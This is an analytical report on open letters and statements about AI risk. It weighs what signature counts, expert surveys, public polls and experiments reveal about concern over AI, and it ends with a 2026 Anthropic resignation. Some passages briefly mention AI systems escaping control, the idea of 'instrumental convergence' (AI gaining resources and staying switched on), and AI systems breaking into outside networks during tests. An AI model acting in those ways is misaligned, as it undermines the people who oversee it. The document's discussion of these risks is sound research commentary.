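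The pause letter has footnotes, which make it look more like a paper than most open letters do. The signatories state that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and a note lists about a dozen works. These include refereed papers, preprints and popular books, one of them by Tegmark. Also listed is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues criticised large language models for problems that do not require human-competitive intelligence, namely their energy use, the prejudice they absorb from their training data, and their production of fluent text that readers mistake for understanding.

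The authors' public reply to the letter was mostly about its priorities, but they also objected to being cited. According to PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed that AI companies were in an out-of-control race but denied that anybody had developed a "digital mind". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work was in the same footnote, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existing dangers worse. Tegmark answered that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That is a fair rule, but the sentence was about human-competitive AI, which Bender and Dori-Hacohen had not written about. A referee would probably have asked FLI to say which work supported which claim. Nobody did, so the cited authors raised the problem in the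 press after thousands of people had signed.

The extinction statement avoids this trouble because it cites nothing. Meyer warned readers that the sentence quoted in the article was "not a sample quote but the whole thing". It gives no mechanism, probability or date, so a critic has nothing to refute. Three weeks later, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supplied an argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which grouped the dangers under malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations, and AI systems that escape control. But the signatories had endorsed the sentence before that paper came out, and there is no reason to assume that they would all have accepted its argument.

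The statement gives no argument, so it is testimony from people who know the field about how seriously they take a danger. Testimony can be good evidence. Most patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without asking to see the studies, but the doctor has seen the illness before and has often learned later whether a diagnosis was right. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions caused by technology. The signatories know far more than most people about how AI systems work and how fast they are improving, so their worry is worth investigating. Their expertise gives less support to ranking the danger beside pandemics and nuclear war, because that also requires knowledge of those dangers.

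*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is harder to classify. It appeared in *Science* in May 2024 with 25 authors, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The authors give reasons and references. They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They also want governments to prepare rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain abilities. In their summary, they concede that there is "a lack of consensus" about how to manage the risks, which few organisers would admit in an open letter.

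In other ways the paper resembles a letter. *Science* ran it as a Policy Forum, a format for policy arguments rather than new results. An early version appeared a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the *Science* version came out the day before the next summit opened in Seoul. No experiment could show that a third of the budget is the right share, and Kahneman and Harari were not included as co-authors for their knowledge of machine learning. Some later researchers have cited the paper much as journalists cite a list of signatories. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites it to show that Hinton, Bengio and other prominent researchers think intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, then gives the extinction statement as a second example.

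Authors still usually have more say over a text than signatories do. Journals such as *Science* expect every author to have contributed to the work and approved the final text. An author with serious objections to the *Science* paper could have argued for changes or withdrawn. Most people who sign an open letter can only accept or refuse the finished text, and some sign despite many objections.

### What a signature shows

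In spring 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. For their paper *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest through written forms. The students wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer-reviewed, though the interviewees read and approved how it presented their views.

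Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research company, did not believe anyone who signed had expected one. Several doubted that a pause was the right step, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought "the request was not the right one" and that the reasons were wrong too. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One signatory, who asked to stay anonymous, had not read the whole letter.

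Yet everyone the students heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and all of the interviewees agreed with the letter to some extent. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that you never agree with everything in a document like this, and added, "You weigh it up." Many signatories had an audience in mind. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, and some wanted the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, was thinking of governments, and said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." These people signed roughly as people vote, to support the better of two options, so their signatures do not show which parts of the letter they agreed with.

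Struckman and Kupiec point out that they heard only from people who signed, so their paper leaves out everyone who refused. Only about a quarter of the people they wrote to responded. Doubters may be over-represented among them, since someone with mixed feelings may have had more to explain than someone who agreed with every word. MIT News repeated WIRED's summary that relatively few signatories were really worried about a looming threat to humanity. That is true of the 37 who replied, but it is weak evidence about the other 30,000 or so. Applying it to all of them is the same mistake as treating the signatories as representative of the whole profession.

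A remark like Vardi's can therefore show that some signatures mean much less than they seem to, but not how many. Organisers could find out by asking signatories. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, partly does this by printing comments from individual signatories on its website. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help "establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing these voluntarily. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed with a warning that the plan works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". A reader can learn more from these two comments than from the rise in the number of signatories from 1,171 to 1,386 by the time Sutskever's comment appeared.

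Some signatures are not evidence of support, because the person never signed. In its first days, the pause letter's public list included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who quickly said that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. Such pranks are easy to spot when the name is famous, but a false signature from an obscure lecturer could stay on a list for years.

The opposite error is to treat a missing name as a refusal. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, described the signatories as a "rare coalition of prominent figures". Hendrycks reported that other groups had supported the statement privately but were afraid to sign. An organiser has reason to believe in hidden supporters, and outsiders cannot count them. But the claim is plausible because the statement attacks one of the richest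 companies in the field, and a group might depend on Anthropic for money, jobs or access to its models. People can also sign under pressure, for instance because a supervisor or most of their colleagues already have.

### How many people do a thousand names represent?

Suppose two scientific fields have 20,000 researchers each. In one, 10% agree with a proposed letter, and in the other 60% do. If 1,000 researchers who agree with the letter sign it in each field, the two lists of names look equally impressive.

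| | Field where 10% agree | Field where 60% agree |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who agree | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of them who must sign to give 1,000 names | 50% | 8.3% |
| Researchers who do not agree | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of them who must sign to give a rival letter 1,000 names | 5.6% | 12.5% |

The number of names on a letter is N × p × q, where N is the size of the field, p is the share who agree, and q is the share of that group who sign. Readers see only the total, so to work out p they would also need q, which depends on how many people the organiser reached, how strongly they felt and what they might risk by signing. A small minority whose members all know each other can easily have a high q, while q may be very low in a field where most people mildly agree, because few of them hear about the letter or bother to fill in the form.

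The 1,000 signatures show only that at least 5% of the 20,000 researchers agree, since others may agree without signing. This minimum assumes that everyone who signed agrees with the letter. If 200 of them signed despite disagreeing, as Vardi did, the minimum falls to 4%.

Sometimes it is enough to show that at least a few experts hold a view. Before 2023, people often said that no serious AI researcher worried about extinction, and a single signature from Hinton or Bengio refutes that. The extinction statement was well suited to refuting this claim, which was also Hendrycks's purpose. It is less useful for finding out whether most AI researchers are worried, or whether the worried ones are right.

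The last row of the table shows why a rival letter does not settle the matter either. In October 2020 two groups of scientists published opposite advice on Covid-19 within about ten days of each other. The Great Barrington Declaration, by Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, proposed that people at low risk live normally and build up immunity through infection, while societies concentrated on protecting the old and the ill. The John Snow Memorandum replied in *The Lancet* that controlling the disease through immunity from natural infection was "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence", and that governments should keep restrictions until they could suppress the virus.

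The Great Barrington Declaration eventually had more than 900,000 signatures, although its organisers counted only about 16,000 signatories as medical or public health scientists. Journalists found an apparently fake name, "Dr Johnny Bananas", on the list. The John Snow Memorandum had about 6,900 signatures from scientists and health workers, less than a hundredth of the declaration's total. The declaration's opponents could answer that most of its signatories had no relevant training, and that *The Lancet* had published the memorandum under a title beginning "Scientific consensus". But neither signatures on a website nor publication on a journal's letters page can establish that a consensus exists.

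John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who had himself criticised lockdowns, tried to compare the quality of the two lists by looking at each text's original leading signatories in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories for COVID-19 strategy* (2022). By his measure, 21 of the 47 behind the declaration and 15 of the 34 behind the memorandum were among the most cited scientists in their fields, nearly the same share. The memorandum's leading signatories were much better known on Twitter, where all 34 had accounts, compared with 19 of the declaration's 47. Ioannidis suggested that this had helped to make the memorandum look like the dominant view. His figures do not show which view most epidemiologists held, or whether a country could in practice have shielded its old people while the virus spread among everyone else. The second question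 was the crux of the dispute, and answering it required evidence about households, care homes and immunity.

The closest pair of opposing letters in AI is the extinction statement and the British Computer Society (BCS) letter. According to Fortune, the society had already called the proposed pause unrealistic and said that it "played into the hands of bad actors". The BCS letter had more signatures than the extinction statement had at its launch, but the BCS could ask its members to sign, while CAIS had at first approached selected experts. Signature counts, including the pause letter's much higher one, don't show whether optimists or pessimists are more numerous in computing.

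### Asking researchers directly

A survey of 400 researchers picked at random from each of the two imaginary fields would easily tell the fields apart if everyone answered, even though 1,000 signatures could not. The results would nearly always fall within about three percentage points of the true 10% in one field and five points of the true 60% in the other.

Most researchers don't answer surveys of experts. Grace and her co-authors invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part, about 15%. The team offered payment, and when they checked for bias they found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About two thirds also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely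 than bad ones. Many respondents therefore held both views, but no AI letter of 2023 contained a sentence that expressed both.

It is useful to check that men and women, or Europeans and Americans, reply to a survey at similar rates, but worried people may still reply more often than unworried ones. Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are worried about catastrophe and 600 are not. If 60 of the worried researchers and 40 of the others reply, the response rate is 10% and the pollster reports that 60% of researchers are worried, when the true share is 40%. This selection bias is milder than with a letter, because the pollster chose whom to ask without regard to their opinions and can report how many did not reply.

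The wording of a question can affect a survey's results as much as the choice of respondents. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked US college graduates how likely humanity was to be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and were shown some rare events for comparison. Most AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates are, but they have no more data on human extinction.

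*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a summer 2024 survey of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. It asked them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. The team sorted thousands of answers by hand and reported "a very different story" from the existential fears that had made headlines. They valued the answers as evidence of what concerns the people who build the technology, not as predictions. They also complained that the variety of views in the field was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits. Academics in the survey were stricter than the British public about companies training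 models on people's work without permission.

The UCL findings and those of Grace and her colleagues seem contradictory because the two teams asked about different things. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already here. The questions also fit each team's research focus. Grace's group, AI Impacts, studies the long-term future of AI, while the UCL centre studies responsible innovation. Critics of the extinction statement can therefore accurately cite one survey, and its supporters the other.

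### What experts believe, and whether reading changes it

Field's survey is much smaller than either of these, but it comes closest to explaining why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also funded the study. Field acknowledged that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

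The participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five show how much the answers varied by statement and by who was answering. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
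| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. These views are compatible, so two open letters, each stating only one of them, could have attracted some of the same signatories.

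Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some participants saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that might pursue its own aims. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Field took this to mean that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation between knowing that term and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also just as well run the other way, since people who worry about a subject tend to read more about it than people who have dismissed it.

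Field also makes an error in the summary, stating that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well and about 16% more knew a little about it, so the summary understates how many had heard of it. Readers can find this mistake because Field published the numbers. Those who suspect a similar mistake behind a sentence in an open letter usually have no data to check.

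Halfway through the survey, Field ran a small experiment in which the software gave each participant one of four passages at random. One was by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general. The third was a dramatic account of the near future from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The last, used as the comparison, was a WIRED article about misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. Participants then rated the same nine statements again.

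Participants in Field's study moved slightly towards concern after the reading stage, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it shifted opinion no more clearly than the others. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Arguments may still persuade some experts, but most of these people had just read an argument by a well-known author, which is more than an open letter usually offers. If letters influence researchers, the list of names is more likely to be responsible than the text, and Field's passages had no such list.

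Expert opinion can change quickly when the technology advances. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. By the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release, that date had moved up to 2047. A survey from 2023 or 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what researchers think at the end of 2026, after AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics and broken into outside networks during tests.

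A survey from this autumn suggests that opinion on the speed of development has also moved. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced ("frontier") systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In the survey by Grace and colleagues three years earlier, about 35% wanted progress to be slower than it was at the time, and slightly more wanted it to be faster. The comparison is rough because different people answered different questions, and "slowing or stopping" groups people who want a few months of extra testing with people who want the work to end. A response rate as low as Field's could also explain a good part of the gap.

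Even so, the 2026 figure is better evidence of support for slowing down than any list of signatories, provided that the researchers surveyed were reasonably representative of the field. People can answer a confidential survey without their employer, their funder or a reporter finding out, so surveys are a good way to look for the silent supporters Hendrycks described and the silent opponents organisers seldom mention.

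## What the evidence shows about public attention and concern

The Future of Life Institute credits the pause letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk, but it is not clear that the public joined in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have won headlines but changed little. They consider the extinction statement the most successful attempt to capture public attention, but see "little strong evidence" that warnings like it made people more interested in regulating AI. They write that three years of prominent talk about extinction have not led large numbers of people to press governments to act.

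All four authors work in advocacy or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to engage with AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the danger of extinction is real and want governments to reduce it, so they have no motive to belittle the letters' cause. But they have a professional interest in public campaigns, which they recommend instead.

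Trippenbach and his colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers that they cannot connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that people respond to AI warnings in these ways. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to count against the first reason because it did sway opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, people can face the thought of mass death when the danger is familiar, and the main obstacle for AI letters is that nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover.

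### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues tracked worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025 using Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term compared with other times and other terms. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when CAIS released the extinction statement, and then fell back. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, with peaks after news reports about the deaths of a Belgian man, a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose much above zero only after the last of these reports, in August 2025.

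These data support only part of the argument. The extinction statement led people to look up its subject, but the effect was brief and did not extend to regulation.

Google Trends also makes small changes hard to see, because it sets the highest point on a chart at 100 and scales everything else to match. If "AI suicide" peaks at 1,000 searches an hour while "AI regulation" rises from 2 to 8, interest in regulation has quadrupled, but the chart shows a rise from 0 to 1. A chart can also miss interest that people express in other search terms. Someone who had just heard about the pause letter might search for "pause AI" or "Elon Musk letter", and neither would count as a search for "AI extinction".

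### Which warnings make people want to act

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

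Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. For messages about jobs and children, a plain statement of the risk worked better than an appeal to consensus, the tested approach most similar to a list of signatories.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that a message fails. If all 18 had made people want to sign a petition, one would still have come last. With three messages per theme, a single badly chosen one can lower the average. This happened with mental health, where removing one message written as a personal story raised the theme's score to about zero. The winning theme may not produce much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected them with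 politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The Seismic Foundation had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects, 60% were worried about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls were also concerned about losing control of AI. Fear of losing control was therefore about as common as the worries that did best in the message test, but it seemed less likely to make people act.

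### Eleven weeks in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month, the pause letter appeared and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a magazine article calling for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google and warned about the technology. CAIS published the extinction statement on 30 May. If public concern rose between February and June, any of these events could have caused it.

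The events also influenced each other. GPT-4 prompted the pause letter, and Hinton's departure made his signature on the extinction statement bigger news. Only an experiment could separate their effects. Even perfect polling before and after each event could not, because part of the statement's effect depended on Hinton's departure four weeks earlier.

The best polls from the weeks after the pause letter come from Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group. In April 2023, it polled 2,444 US adults and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one. The polling company YouGov had recently found 58 to 61% in favour. In one version of its question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities told them only that "some" had signed and that others disagreed.

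Support was seven to ten points lower in the Rethink Priorities poll, which played down the signatories, than in YouGov's. This comparison is the closest thing in the 2023 polls to a test of whether naming endorsers persuades people, but it is a poor test because the two organisations used different samples and Rethink Priorities also added an opposing view. YouGov's results suggest that the number of signatories made little difference, since support varied by only three points across its three versions of the question.

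People could support a pause without being very worried about AI. In the April poll, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

The April poll also bears on the argument that letters reveal hidden agreement. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while about 9% actually thought so. Americans therefore did not underestimate how many others shared this fear, which suggests the public did not need a letter to reveal hidden agreement. Such agreement may still exist among AI researchers, who have careers to protect.

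### Why agreement is not persuasion

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the extinction statement came out, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Organisers can fairly cite this as evidence that the statement was broadly in line with public opinion, but it does not show that the statement changed anyone's mind. Many respondents may have first read the statement during the poll, and most of them might have agreed with it just as readily in January. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster shows them, particularly if it sounds responsible and agreeing requires nothing of them.

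Rethink Priorities asked one question in both months, which gives better evidence of change. The share of Americans who did not worry about AI at all in daily life fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. If you picked one American at random from each month, there was a 52% chance that the one from June was more worried, where 50% would mean no difference. Hinton's warning and the extinction statement both came between these polls, and together they seem to have made very little difference to everyday worry.

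The comparison could have missed larger effects. The April poll was taken after the pause letter, so it cannot show what people thought before any of the 2023 letters. The June poll was taken within four days of the extinction statement, too soon to capture opinions that changed slowly as people talked about it.

People's estimates of the danger also varied widely. In a June poll, the mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. A campaigner could accurately cite the first figure and a sceptic the last.

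Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 31% or so who disagreed. The most common, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, with climate change a frequent example. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some still thought AI needed careful monitoring.

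The comparison may therefore have reduced public agreement with the statement, even though it helped to show how seriously the signatories took the danger. Nobody can tell from these answers by how much, because Rethink Priorities did not test the statement without the comparison.

### Testing the distraction claim on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested whether reading warnings of extinction makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

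Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The June participants rated all three.

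The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. An adjusted P value near zero means chance is unlikely to explain the result, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
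| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

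The extinction headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people take immediate harm less seriously, and in February they made people take it more seriously. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

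One result does support the critics. In May, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four of the tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they adjusted for this, the May result narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not recur in June. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because the data rule out a large distraction effect of this kind but not a small one.

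These participants also read only headlines and answered immediately afterwards. An open letter adds famous names, and months of coverage might have effects that five headlines do not. More importantly, participants could rate extinction higher without rating bias lower, whereas attention in real life is limited.

### What people and institutions did in 2023

Data on behaviour avoid that problem but are weaker evidence about causes. Worldwide interest in AI was growing throughout 2023, and after the spring's warnings people searched more for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright than they had in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Prominent critics such as Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster than before. The letters may have helped them, since reporters covering a warning about extinction needed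 sources who disagreed with it.

To estimate the effect of extinction talk on other searches, a researcher has to separate it from the general growth in interest in AI. The simplest causal model assumes that general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and present harms. It also assumes that searches about existential risk may affect searches about present harms, and that the remaining causes of each are unrelated. With Google data from January 2022 onwards, this model gives the following estimates of how much interest in each topic changes when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation.

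| Search topic | Estimated change, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |

These figures suggest that extinction talk took some interest away from copyright and added some to a leading campaign against bias. But they assume that the remaining causes are unrelated, which is almost certainly false. When Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, the hearing could have led people to search for both extinction and bias. Interest created by the hearing would then appear in the model as an effect of extinction talk. Hidden causes that raised one kind of search and lowered the other would make extinction talk appear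 to reduce interest, so the copyright figure is no more reliable than the others.

Grants for work on present harms grew. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly quadrupling the yearly amount. Its support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may reflect priorities from before the letters. Policy was also mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, but at Britain's summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

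### Editors, funders and legislators

The distraction claim is most plausible for editors, funders and legislators, who have to divide limited space, money or time. Neither the Zurich experiments nor the search data show how these groups choose. To find out how a foundation chooses, a researcher would need to see the applications it rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

Editors are the easiest of the three to study because their choices are public. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 English-language news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model identified the negative effects of AI in each article and sorted them by type of risk. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include job losses and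 inequality, received the most coverage. Right-leaning American outlets gave the most coverage to misuse of AI by criminals and others.

Extinction had therefore not dominated the news in those countries. The critics could still be right that it displaced other stories, because a total for almost three years does not show which stories editors dropped in the week of the extinction statement. Present harms also compete with each other for coverage. The sample contained little about risks from how people use AI systems, such as relying on them too much, which Kapoor and Narayanan thought the pause letter had missed. The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles, so it may not reflect what politicians and officials read.

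### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Even a letter that gains attention could do harm if it made people trust scientists less. The best experiments on this come from other fields. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (John Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 1,235 Americans each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. Participants found the scientist about equally credible after five of the six statements, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the statements affected trust in climate scientists in general.

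Scientists therefore don't lose credibility just by demanding a specific policy. They may lose it if the audience dislikes the policy or thinks it is outside their field. This suggests that AI letters calling for safety research pose little risk to the signatories' credibility, while the effect of demanding a pause or a prohibition depends on who is reading.

Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) found a much larger loss of trust in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following year, Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans, telling some about the endorsement and giving the others unrelated information. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to get information about Covid vaccines from it. They also trusted US scientists in general somewhat less.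 Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

Unlike this endorsement, most AI letters do not ask readers to choose a party, and their organisers have recruited signatories from both left and right. But an audience can come to see a cause as partisan even if the organisers don't intend it. If AI risk became a partisan issue in the United States, scientists who signed letters about it could lose trust, as *Nature* did.

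### One resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though not fake. He also thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

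No earlier warning with a comparable count came close. Lichtenberg (2026) collected some of the figures for the three resignations in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Date | Post | Views |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Gary Marcus promotes the pause letter | Over 5 million |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI over safety | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million in 48 hours |
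| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Over 115 million in about a day |

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably lower. There is no equivalent figure for the open letters, because most people heard about them from the news.

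Employees of AI companies had published their letter about pacing AI development only two months earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered it alongside a rival appeal about the importance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The employees' letter had far more people behind it than Coxon's post, and much more senior ones, but Lichtenberg thought the response to Coxon was far larger.

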